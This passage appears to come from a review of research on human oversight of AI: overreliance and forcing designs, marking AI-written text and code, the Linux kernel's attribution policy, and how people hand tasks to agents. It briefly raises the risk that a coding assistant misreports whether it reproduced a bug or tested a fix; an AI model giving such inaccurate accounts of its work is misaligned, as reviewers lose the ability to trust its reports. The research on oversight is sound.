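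Participants also had a practical objection. One pointed out that a product team's plan for selling the software may conflict with the AI ethics team's aims, and asked "who wins out?" Participants proposed that the teams disclose their goals and reach some agreement before they start, so that they don't argue over individual seams later.

That would probably help where the teams have misunderstood each other, but it is less convincing where their interests differ. A company that sells lending software has a commercial reason not to advertise its outdated rules, and a frank meeting would not remove it. The process also lets a team with too many seams rank them by how well they fit business goals, so the product team could justify dropping the embarrassing ones. The bank has more reason to want the seams shown, since it loses good customers like Ahmed when the software is wrong. So it may matter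 a great deal whether the seller or the bank chooses what goes on the card.

Some participants also wanted to know how much each seam mattered. One imagined figures showing that one mismatch affected 35 per cent of the AI's decisions and another only 10 per cent. Such figures would help a team choose between seams and help an officer know how often to expect each problem.

### Making people think before they accept

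A card works only if the officer reads it and acts on it, and overreliance was the breakdown that most worried participants. Other research addresses overreliance with friction, a deliberate step that slows users down so that they think before accepting or approving something. One form is the cognitive forcing function, which interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision. AI researchers borrowed the idea from medicine, where examples include using checklists and pausing before settling on a diagnosis.

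*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times out of four. When it was wrong, it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

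Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one version also showed them how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain. The three forcing designs provided the same suggestion and explanation, but only after people clicked a button, made their own choice (which they could then change), or waited 30 seconds while an on-screen message claimed that the AI was processing the image, depending on the design.

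| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI advice shown immediately | AI advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs reduced overreliance but didn't come close to removing it. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people who had no AI still did far better than people with a forcing design. On the harder task of getting both the ingredient and its replacement right, the reduction in overreliance was not statistically significant, though forcing raised the share of correct answers from 3 to 9 per cent.

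Across all questions, the forcing designs did no better than showing the advice immediately. A quarter of the advice was wrong, and a rough calculation from the adjusted averages suggests that forcing made people slightly worse at using good advice. When the AI was right, they would have picked the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and about 72 per cent without it. This gap could be noise. If it is real, the value of forcing depends on whether following a bad recommendation does more harm than rejecting a good one.

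The confidence statement made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to direct people's attention by marking an AI's guesses, but fewer than fifty people on average saw each design, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Average trust and liking did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and the simpler ones, but people who liked and trusted a system less tended to do better when its advice was wrong. A company that chooses the interface its users prefer could therefore let more errors through. Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. The share of them who got the whole task right despite wrong advice rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant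 change.

Later work has produced mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about protecting people from manipulative AI conversations, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested giving people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest. This reduced overreliance in two studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. However, *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions were better than no explanation but less effective than complete ones.

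Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the later experiment closest to Seamful XAI, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first produced a plan and then a draft based on it. In three of the five tasks, they had planted an error in the plan, such as a missing step. One group had to pick a step and say what the AI must have assumed when including it. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

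Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. Combining the two exercises may not have helped, and may even have been harmful. In twelve separate interviews, however, people thought the "what if" question was more helpful. As in the meal experiment, users' opinions were a poor guide to which design worked.

This is encouraging for Seamful XAI, since both approaches direct people to the assumptions behind an AI's output. But forcing people to think helps only if they have the information they need or can find it. Ghosh and colleagues asked users to work out the assumptions themselves, from a plan and source material they could read. Nadia could not have discovered from Ahmed's application that Loandao's loan limit was out of date, whether she looked at it for 30 seconds or an hour.

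A card would give Nadia the missing information and make the check easy, because she would only have to count Ahmed's loans. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it. This gives some reason to expect a specific card to work better than an ordinary explanation. A proper test would give loan officers a set of applications, some of which the software had rejected under an outdated rule, and show the card to half of the officers. It would have to count both the sound and the bad rejections that the officers overturned.

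### Oversight as a job

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less. People who oversee AI at work may do it for months, and may have far more cases than they can check properly.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with twelve people who had graded student work, half from computer science and half from psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI had given to 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Although they were told to oversee the AI, most started grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient. Some felt useless or bored, and one said the format of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

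In a second session, the four groups designed better interfaces on paper. Two groups left out "accept" and "reject" buttons for each test and kept only a button for finishing the whole task. They wanted the interface to make clear that the job was to oversee the grading, and buttons on every test would have encouraged people to grade each one. Another proposal separated finding errors from correcting them. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, so that an overseer could start with, for example, unusual answers or students who had only just failed. One participant wanted to begin with the marks that the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most".

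These designs seem to conflict with the research on forcing. An accept button on every test is a form of friction, and the participants wanted to get rid of it. The number of decisions probably explains the difference. People can think hard about a dozen meals but not about 82 answers in 20 minutes, so if every answer had a button, they would mostly click it without much thought. Without the buttons, though, if overseers check only the answers they select, no person has looked at the others, and anyone who relies on the marks ought to know that.

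Overseers may also choose what to check based on how the checking makes them feel. One participant looked for answers that the AI had marked too generously, and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another in the same group looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and had a better experience. If overseers prefer the more pleasant search, they will correct marks that are too low more often than marks that are too high.

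Faas and colleagues concluded that overseers need to understand their role and the AI, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other people and the AI. They combined these findings with a model from work psychology to produce twelve points for designers to consider. They did not test whether any of the paper designs would help people catch more errors.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) later built some of these ideas into a working system, which they describe in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped the course's 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations per week and give feedback on its behavior. After the first six weeks, the tutors described the work as repetitive. Their biggest complaint was that they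 couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. For most of the course it had none, because the lecturer wanted to be sure the feedback was good before using it to change the assistant.

In week 9, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations by features such as length, save them for later, share interesting ones with each other, and send messages to students. They also received comments on their feedback. The researchers used the feedback collected so far to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly so it would give shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

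Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, which let them focus on conversations they found interesting. Sharing gave them what one tutor called "a sense of community", although in the questionnaires all but one rated the oversight work as no more sociable than before. Seven tutors reported a greater sense of mastery. All eight still questioned whether their feedback made a difference; the assistant had changed once, and they wanted to see continual changes.

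The tutors were also unsure what they were aiming for. One noticed that they had criticized the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that better design can't solve this. An interface can display a standard and show tutors where they disagree, but someone has to decide how the assistant should behave and take responsibility for that decision.

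The study can't show how much the changes helped, because it had only eight tutors, no comparison group and about three weeks with the new interface. It also examined the quality of the work rather than the number of bad answers that tutors found. But the tutors' main complaint would also apply to Nadia. If she sends Ahmed's application for review and nobody corrects the loan limit, Loandao will reject the next customer with four loans for the same reason. After enough of these rejections, she might reasonably wonder whether contesting the software is worth the effort. Whoever puts the card on her screen should make sure that her objections reach someone who can change the rule.

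## Marking which words and which code came from an AI

The loan officers and tutors at least knew which output came from the machine. People who write with an AI usually end up with a single text that mixes their work with the AI's, and they may soon be unable to tell which parts they wrote.

### How soon people lose track

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller et al., 2025) tested this with 184 people in the US and the UK, about three-quarters of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. For each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans, participants came up with five ideas, each a few keywords long, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They produced half of the ideas and half of the sentences alone and used a chatbot for the rest. For the AI-assisted ideas, they had to paste in the chatbot's text and could edit it only by deleting.

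About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory. Participants were right about the idea 65.8 per cent of the time and about the sentence 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

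How well they did depended on who had done what. These figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model:

| Who produced what | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Person did both | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI's idea, person's sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person's idea, AI's sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI did both | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the AI had supplied the idea and the person had written it up, people mistakenly claimed about 62 per cent of the ideas as their own, which is worse than chance.

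The design of the test probably made this figure worse. Participants saw only the sentence, not the original keywords, and 58 per cent said that writing style could help them decide. Anyone who saw a sentence in their own style had a reason to think the idea was theirs too. But a finished report has the same problem, since it contains the sentences but not the brainstorming.

Asking people how sure they are would not help much. Average confidence about the source of the idea was 80 out of 100 in the worst row of the table and 85 when people had worked without AI. When the idea and the sentence came from different sources, people who identified the idea's source correctly were hardly more confident than people who got it wrong.

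Zindulka and colleagues also used a model to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that people who recognized an item remembered the source of the idea 39 per cent of the time and the source of the sentence 62 per cent. When people didn't remember, they tended to guess that ideas were their own and that sentences were the AI's.

Forty short items produced in one sitting are easier to mix up than one long report. Most writers could look up their old chats, but a journal or a court may ask about AI use months later. The researchers suggest showing different colours or animations while the AI is generating, and keeping histories that show whether each passage came from a person or the AI. They mention seamful design as a source of ideas, but did not test any of these designs.

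### Colours, histories and percentages

Software can mark authorship most reliably when text is first inserted. If a writer pastes a paragraph from an AI panel in the same program, the program can identify the source. It can then colour the paragraph, log the paste, and update a running total of how much the writer and the AI have each contributed.

*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes HaLLMark, a text editor with a panel beside it for prompting GPT-4. Text pasted from the panel turns orange. A timeline shows each prompt as a coloured block and each new line by the writer as a grey one. Hovering over a prompt highlights the text that came from it. A pie chart shows what percentage of the text came from the AI.

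If the writer rewrites part of an orange passage, the new words lose their colour and count as the writer's. Writers can also mark text green by hand to show that the AI influenced it. The researchers tried to detect influence automatically, by measuring how similar the writer's text was to the AI's and by using a classifier for AI text, but found neither method reliable enough. Relying on manual marking is a weakness because writers must notice and remember where an idea came from, though they do so within minutes rather than after a week.

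Thirteen published creative writers each wrote two stories for 20 minutes, one in HaLLMark and one in a plain editor with the same AI. On average, AI text made up 3.48 per cent of the HaLLMark stories and 13.66 per cent of the plain-editor stories. Writers also felt more comfortable publishing the HaLLMark story under their own name, rating their comfort 4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.39 for the plain-editor story.

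Writers sent about as many prompts with HaLLMark as without it, so the colours did not clearly make them rely less on the AI. They must have pasted less of the output or rewritten more of it. One writer said that watching the highlights and the pie chart "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". That could mean revising carefully or just swapping words until the orange went away, and the percentage would fall either way.

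Hoque and colleagues reviewed policies on AI-assisted writing and found that the Authors Guild limited AI-generated text to 5 per cent but didn't specify how to measure it. The average HaLLMark story meets that limit, with 3.48 per cent AI-generated text. But writers had marked another 2.99 per cent of the text as influenced by the AI, and if that counts too, the total is 6.47 per cent, which is over the limit.

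A program can only label text based on the activity it records. If a writer reads a paragraph from a chatbot on their phone and types it into HaLLMark, HaLLMark counts the text as the writer's own. Commercial tools have a similar limit. Grammarly Authorship distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text, according to *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026). But pasted text can come from a chatbot or from the writer's own notes.

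### A song list that its owner never touched

*Souffleur* (Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist, 2026) is a more recent design for people who think aloud with a voice agent on their phone. It replaces the usual chat transcript with a stack of short topic headings, each with a line for what the person has decided. The person's colour is orange and the agent's is blue. A dot on each topic shows who contributed most of the words. It takes one side's colour if that side said at least 65 per cent of them, and otherwise it is split in two.

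The researchers wanted the colours partly because of early trials. One participant, a relative of the first author, used the system in twelve sessions over nine days. Of the 75 operations in her workspace, 68 came from automatic extraction (software pulling items out of the conversation), 7 from the agent, and none from her. The agent also wrote six drafts of her song list, and she didn't edit any of them.

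The participant built the song list by talking, though a reader of those numbers alone would conclude that she contributed nothing. The researchers describe the list as one she "had built" over four sessions. In one case, the speech recognition never produced the title of a Low German song, and only spoken corrections got the right title onto the list. A log of operations records all of this as the software's work.

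Counting words goes wrong in a different way. Suppose someone says "let's hold it at the lake instead" and the agent replies with 60 words about parking, rain and picnic tables. The person said 7 of the 67 words, or about 10 per cent, so the topic gets a blue dot even though the lake was the person's idea. Souffleur's decision lines are more useful here because they are supposed to record only what the person agreed to, though they still don't show who suggested it.

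Wolter and colleagues compared Souffleur with a chat transcript in a study with 48 people, who each had a short conversation and resumed it after a game of tic-tac-toe. They found no reliable difference in how easily people followed the conversation, how fast they resumed it or how much they remembered. The study was too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. It also can't show whether the colours work, because the transcript already separated the two speakers by position and style, and nobody asked participants which ideas had been theirs.

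Souffleur keeps the full wording of the conversation a tap or two away. In an earlier trial run with nine people, nobody tapped anything while they were talking, so a mark that people need to check during a conversation should probably be visible without a tap.

### Twenty words and five changes

The trouble with both logs and word counts is easier to see in a single sentence. This one is invented. A woman on a town's library committee types a prompt: "Write one sentence saying the library should lend tools, since people hardly ever use them." The AI writes 20 words:

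*The library should lend tools as well as books, because most households use a drill only once or twice yearly.*

She changes five of them:

*The library should lend tools as well as books, because most families need a ladder maybe once or twice annually.*

A word-level mark shows 15 of the 20 words, or 75 per cent, as the AI's, while a sentence-level mark labels the sentence "AI, edited". Both are accurate, but neither shows that the proposal and the reason for it came from her prompt. Both marks would look the same if a colleague had read the AI's sentence in a list of suggestions and made the same five changes.

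Word counts also don't measure how much a change matters. If she had changed only "should" to "shouldn't", the sentence would mean the opposite, but the mark would show 95 per cent AI.

Several researchers have tried to describe mixed authorship better. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes an existing scheme that separates, among other cases, writers who plan while the AI writes from writers who carry out the AI's plan. These two cases are close to the two mixed rows in the memory experiment. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) proposes describing each segment of text under six headings: form, generation, evaluation, intent, control and traceability. That could capture the committee member's intent, but filling in six entries is a lot of work for one sentence about ladders.

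Another option is to save the request that led to each AI edit. Xiao built Reactant, where a writer types an instruction into the document next to the relevant text, such as to shorten a paragraph, and an AI agent carries it out. The system then saves the exact instruction, the text before and after, and the agent's list of words it added, deleted or transformed. A co-author who doesn't recognize a sentence can look up who asked for it.

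The agent's list matters because before-and-after copies are ambiguous. If "recieved" becomes "received", the agent may have corrected the word or deleted it and written a new one. Reactant checks that the list is consistent with the two copies, but it relies on the agent to report which of these happened. If the author changes the text by hand between requests, Reactant records only that something outside the system changed it, which could be typing or a paste from another chatbot. So far the evidence for Reactant is the revision history of Xiao's own paper and four months of use by three colleagues.

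Even a complete history may not settle whose work something is, because people mean different things by the question. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, interviewed 18 writers who had used an AI writing system, and found that they judged ownership by style, concept or effort. The library sentence is mostly the AI's in style and the committee member's in concept, and nobody put in much effort. The systems worked identically but looked different, and writers whose interface presented the AI as a partner put more emphasis on its contribution to the concept. So a writer's account of who did what may depend partly on how the software looks.

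*Who Shaped What?* (2026) found something similar in image editing, where people did not always assign credit at the level of detail the editing record captured. It suggests keeping the record and letting creators explain which decisions they consider their own.

Which mark to use depends on what someone needs to know:

| Question | Mark that helps |
|---|---|
| Does the text stay under a publisher's limit? | Percentage of AI words |
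| Which words did the writer leave as the AI wrote them? | Colour on each word |
| Why did this sentence change? | Each request, with the text before and after |
| Whose idea was it? | Saved prompts, plus the writer's own account |

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) proposes combining a live "AI % of draft" meter, faint marks that stay on AI passages, and a revision history that separates human edits from accepted AI text. These would provide most of what the table lists. Writers would still want to switch some of it off, and two of the thirteen HaLLMark users asked for a way to hide the highlighting because it could become distracting.

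None of these marks shows whether anyone has checked the text. The AI wrote a factual claim about drills, and the committee member changed it to a claim about ladders, which has no source. The word-level mark now shows "ladder" as human, so a reviewer who checked only the AI-coloured words for errors would skip the word that most needs checking.

### Marks in code

Programmers also forget where their code came from. Zindulka and colleagues cite research on public code repositories that found people often treated copied snippets as their own. But software projects already keep detailed histories, usually with a program called Git, and these are an obvious place to mark which code came from an AI.

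A programmer saves work in Git as a commit, a set of changes with a message explaining them. A commit trailer is a labelled line at the end of that message. Contributors to the Linux kernel have long used the trailer "Signed-off-by" to certify that they have the right to submit the code. Another trailer, such as "Assisted-by", can record AI help.

A trailer applies to the whole commit. Git can also list the last commit that changed each line of a file, so a reader can trace any line to a trailer, but this doesn't record which lines an AI wrote. If an AI wrote 40 lines of tests in a commit of 300 lines, all 300 lead to the same "Assisted-by" trailer. If a person later renames a variable in one of the 40, that line normally leads to the person's commit, which has no such trailer. The line loses its mark for the same reason that the orange disappears in HaLLMark.

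An accurate line-level record has to come from the coding tool as it writes the code. Some tools save part of what is needed. According to Xiao, Claude Code links copies of files to the prompts that preceded them, and aider, another coding tool, saves its changes through Git. But aider can carry out several instructions together, so its history does not necessarily show which instruction led to which line.

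### The kernel's rule, and the argument about it

The Linux kernel's developers discussed AI-assisted contributions at their Maintainers Summit in 2025. Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, then turned the consensus into a written policy. It shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The policy forbids AI agents from adding "Signed-off-by". A person must review the AI's code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. The first version also asked for an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the AI tool and the exact model version.

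In July 2026, kernel developer Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed shortening that trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). He argued that naming models advertised the companies' products for free and gave the project little or no useful information. In an earlier draft, he noted that the short form would still alert reviewers who want to take special care with AI-generated code.

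One developer on the mailing list gave two reasons to keep the model's name. The project could find the commits a model might have affected if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw. The developer could not say whether either would ever prove useful. Both are reasonable uses for the name, but a reviewer deciding how carefully to read needs to know what the AI did.

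Other developers wanted to record that. In a reply to the patch, Ryabitsev (2026) said he had taught his AI agent to add a short list after "LLM", such as "design, codegen, tests". Another developer suggested stating the degree of use, with examples ranging from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". A reviewer would certainly want to know about the last of these, but contributors who don't understand their own code are probably the least likely to say so.

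Brauner replied that the kernel should drop the general rule and let the maintainers of each subsystem set their own. Another proposal, found in the records of syzbot, an automated testing service for the kernel, would have deleted the attribution section.

The project adopted the short form first. A copy of the Linux kernel's policy document, *AI Coding Assistants*, from early September 2026 still included the instruction to add "Assisted-by: LLM". A copy of the official web page from early November has no attribution section, and its bug-fixing instructions no longer tell AI assistants to add the trailer. The project seems to have dropped the requirement, though a web page doesn't prove that it decided to. Both versions require a person to sign off and take responsibility.

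The Linux kernel document also requires an AI assistant that finds a bug to say explicitly if it could not reproduce the bug, or could not build or test its fix. This may help reviewers more than the trailer did. Like the guess marks on the invoices, it points to the work most likely to be wrong. However, it depends on the assistant reporting its own failures accurately, which is a problem for anyone who reviews an agent's code.

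Some projects are stricter. Gentoo, which produces a version of Linux, voted in 2024 to forbid contributions made with AI tools. A ban removes the need for a mark, but it depends just as much on contributors' honesty, because reviewers often can't tell AI code from human code by reading it.

That also makes it difficult to measure how often developers disclose AI use. Counting trailers gives the number of commits with disclosed AI use, but calculating a rate also requires the number with undisclosed AI use. When 200 of 1,000 commits carry the trailer, the disclosure rate is 100 per cent if no other commits used AI and 25 per cent if 600 others did.

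### What disclosure costs the person who discloses

People have a reason to hide their use of AI, because others may think less of them. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. People who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who did not, in roles that included professors, supervisors and analysts. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but it fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

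Hiding AI use therefore risks a larger loss of trust to avoid a smaller one. Suppose, as an invented example, that disclosure lowers trust by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 25. A person who cares only about trust does better by hiding AI use unless the chance of exposure is above 40 per cent. Most people also care about being honest, and some would face worse than a loss of trust. But when a project relies on voluntary trailers and has no good way to detect AI code, its most honest contributors take a penalty that the others avoid.

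The writers who tried HaLLMark had similar worries. One feared that readers would "nitpick" a fully transparent text and criticize the use of AI harshly. Another was happy to share the timeline and highlighted text but not the percentages, because readers might reduce the work to a single number. The committee member might feel the same about a "75 per cent AI" label on a proposal that was her idea. A mark that includes her prompt would be fairer to her, though readers may not look past the percentage.

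People fail to disclose AI use for reasons other than fear of criticism. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier research in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still did not name the AI as an author. In their own study, they also found people who sincerely believed that an AI's idea was theirs. Because nobody can tell these two groups apart from the outside, the researchers argue that disclosure can't rely on intentions and memory alone, and that software may need to log AI use automatically.

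An automatic log would help writers who forget what came from an AI and make it harder to hide AI use, but it also lets an employer or publisher monitor how people write. Hoque and colleagues worried about this and pointed to Turnitin, a plagiarism checker for student work that critics say can police students rather than support them. They designed HaLLMark to help writers measure their own compliance with policies, not to enforce those policies, so they let writers change the labels and edit the history. This makes the history little more reliable to a publisher than the writer's own account.

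## Dividing a task between a person and an agent

Once work is finished, marks on text and code show who did what. Someone who hands a whole job to an AI system also needs to know beforehand which parts they will have to handle themselves and, while the job is running, whether the system is working or waiting for them.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A chatbot can recommend a hotel, but an agent can also open the hotel's website, compare the rooms, fill in the form and pay. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) write that an agent should have at least some of these properties: it divides decisions with a person; it acts on websites, files or other software instead of only producing text; it takes many steps, using the result of one to choose the next; and it lets a person supervise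 it, step in and recover from its mistakes. Companies use the word more loosely, and some of the 102 products that Shome and colleagues found marketed as agents, or as something equivalent, were closer to recommendation services.

An agent's independence depends on its setup as well as its model. The same coding agent can stop for approval before every command, or work all night and report in the morning. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes agents by how much they do between points of human involvement. The more an agent does between those points, the more a person depends on the interface to find out what happened.

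### Plans with assigned steps

Many agents draw up a plan before they act. According to the survey *Work Agents* (2026), such a plan records each step's inputs, its result, and which later steps or participants will use that result. The agent needs this information to do the work, but a person can also use it to see what they must supply and which steps can't start until they do.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, built a document editor for scientists that shows the plan and assigns every step to someone. They first looked at the project documents of nine doctoral students, which already held to-do lists, progress notes and open questions, so they put the plan in the document too. When a researcher calls up the agent, it proposes a list of steps. The researcher can rewrite these, add new ones, and assign each to the agent or to themselves. Partway through the work, a plan might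 look like this invented one:

| Step | Assigned to | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find papers on how people give feedback to AI systems | Agent | Done |
| 2. Add papers that the search missed | Researcher | Done |
| 3. Group the papers by method | Agent | Done |
| 4. Choose the groups that matter for the project | Researcher | Waiting |
| 5. Summarize the chosen groups | Agent | Needs step 4 |

Step 4 is clearly the researcher's job, whereas the crew of Asiana 214 had to work out for themselves that they needed to control the airspeed.

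The plan doesn't show whether anyone has checked the agent's steps. If the agent put a paper in the wrong group at step 3, the researcher might choose between the groups without noticing, and the mistake would carry over into the summary. Cocoa does let the researcher check a step before going on, and then correct its output, run it again or change the rest of the plan. It borrows this from the computational notebook, a document that mixes text with pieces of code that run separately.

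Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa in a laboratory study. They could steer the agent better than with a chat interface and found Cocoa no harder to use. Seven more used it in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps explicitly. Both groups were small, and being able to steer an agent doesn't mean a user will notice when it has gone wrong.

Claude Code, Cursor and other coding agents now offer a "plan mode", in which the agent proposes its approach before changing anything. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) describes earlier evidence on explicit planning as mixed, because planning can make a task clearer and the agent easier to steer but also adds mental effort. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) thought planning was worth the effort because it saved them review and repairs later. They questioned the agent's proposals,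 asking for instance why it proposed two classes (units of code), but found it hard to express their goals precisely in ordinary language.

A plan can also serve as a progress display. *Plover* (2026) describes an interface for agents that operate other programs by clicking and typing. A timeline shows which steps are complete, active or failed, and a feed condenses individual clicks into short descriptions of what the agent is trying to do.

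### Taking over

A plan can't cover every interruption, such as a website that asks for a password halfway through. Manus and OpenAI's Operator are agents that work on their own computers while the user watches. Shome and colleagues describe how both handled such interruptions with a "Take Over" button. Manus showed its computer beside the chat, with a progress checklist and a dial for replaying earlier steps. Operator showed a smaller preview inside the chat, which users could enlarge. In both, the user pressed the button, used the mouse and keyboard directly, and then returned control. Operator also asked users to record what they had changed before it continued. OpenAI has since made Operator part of ChatGPT Agent.

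Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use the two products. Most used chatbots regularly, but none had used an agent before. Each person attempted two tasks for 20 minutes apiece, drawn from planning a holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend 2,000 dollars on their own development.

The button caused confusion in the slide task. Operator repeatedly asked participants to take over so that they could sign in to Google Slides, and at least one thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves, complaining, "You're throwing the job back at me." The button showed that the user was about to take control, but not how much of the job they had to do. As in the cockpit, a useful message has to name the task that has been handed over. A request such as "Sign in, then return control so the agent can make the slides" would probably have prevented the misunderstanding.

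Handoffs from person to agent went wrong too. Some participants assumed they should break the job into steps and typed only the first one, and the agent treated that step as the whole job.

People also need to know that something is wrong before they can take over. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked automated visitors. In these cases Operator generally froze without an error message, and one participant later said, "I didn't realize it was failing". Other participants wanted a pause or stop button. Manus accepted new instructions while it was working, but some participants hesitated to send any for fear of derailing it.

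More reporting would not necessarily help. Some participants wanted regular updates and others wanted only the finished result, but people in both groups found the logs hard to read because routine entries obscured the important milestones.

Participants still liked the products. On a standard 100-point usability scale, Manus scored 90.6 for slides and Operator 69.8, while for holidays Manus scored 78.0 and Operator 88.8. Operator's trouble with slide-making websites probably explains part of the gap for slides, though only 9 to 13 people rated each product on each task. The study did not compare different takeover buttons, so it can't show how much a clearer one would help.

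### Sharing a canvas with an agent

A takeover button suits work in which the person and the agent take turns. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied designers who worked on the same canvas at the same time as an agent.

The agent was an add-on for Figma, a program for designing websites and apps. Designers spoke to it and clicked on objects to show what they meant, and a small floating character marked where it was working. The agent went through up to ten cycles per request. In each cycle, it chose and carried out one of 38 operations, such as drawing a rectangle, then compared the canvas before and after to judge whether it had completed its plan.

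Ten professional designers used this first prototype to design one section of a web page and then a whole page. All of them felt they were working with the agent, rather than giving it a job and reviewing the result. They could see where the design was heading and decide what to do in the meantime. For example, one saw the direction the agent was taking at the top of the page and began collecting reference images for the next section.

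Problems began when designers edited the canvas themselves. The agent tracked changes to the canvas as a whole, so it could not tell its own edits from the designer's. For example, if a designer enlarged a heading while the agent was arranging the text below it, the agent might treat the larger heading as an error at its next comparison and shrink it again. The prototype sometimes misinterpreted or reverted designers' edits, and designers who experienced this stopped intervening and saved their ideas for the interview afterwards. The software needed a record of who made each edit, even though the designers knew which edits were their own.

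In the second prototype, CLEO, one component detected changes the designer made while the agent was idle. Another separated the designer's actions from the agent's during the work and summarized each. A third changed the agent's plan only if the designer's edits conflicted with it or suggested a new direction. Designers could also stop the agent or give it further spoken instructions at any time.

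Twelve designers with an average of 4.2 years' experience then used CLEO for two tasks. On the second day of the study, they reviewed recordings of their sessions and explained their actions. Son and colleagues analysed 255 turns, each made up of one request and everything the agent did in response. Designers watched the agent during at least part of 70 per cent of turns and left it to work on its own during at least part of 69 per cent. They worked on the canvas alongside it in 34 per cent, gave it new instructions in 27 per cent and stopped it in 7 per cent.

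Some designers worked alongside the agent by changing one element to show what they wanted. Others did a pending part of the job themselves, or copied the agent's unfinished work and developed the copy separately. Besides correcting mistakes, they did this to see or use a result early (15 per cent of turns) or because the half-finished work gave them a new idea (4 per cent).

In the other 30 per cent of turns, the designers never watched the agent, and they did not intervene. A visible process lets people step in only while they are looking at it. Even when they were watching and saw a reason to intervene, designers who didn't yet know what the agent could do often let it finish.

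The two prototypes had different users and tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of recording who made each edit. The researchers also didn't vary the agent's speed. If an agent finishes a page in two seconds, the designer will have no time to work alongside it and will return to reviewing the result.

### What 695 incidents add

Participants in these studies had little to lose. Wang and colleagues looked for failures with real consequences in two public repositories, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each against its source reports and kept 695, excluding 255 because the system was not an agent, it had caused no actual harm, or the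 failure had not arisen between the agent and the people around it.

Of 280 random records checked from outside the search's candidates, 23 met the criteria, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 more incidents overall. All 23 fitted the existing categories.

Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person was involved in each thing the system contributed. In the other 242, the system took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. They then sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, and one incident could belong to several:

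| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 184 | 40 |
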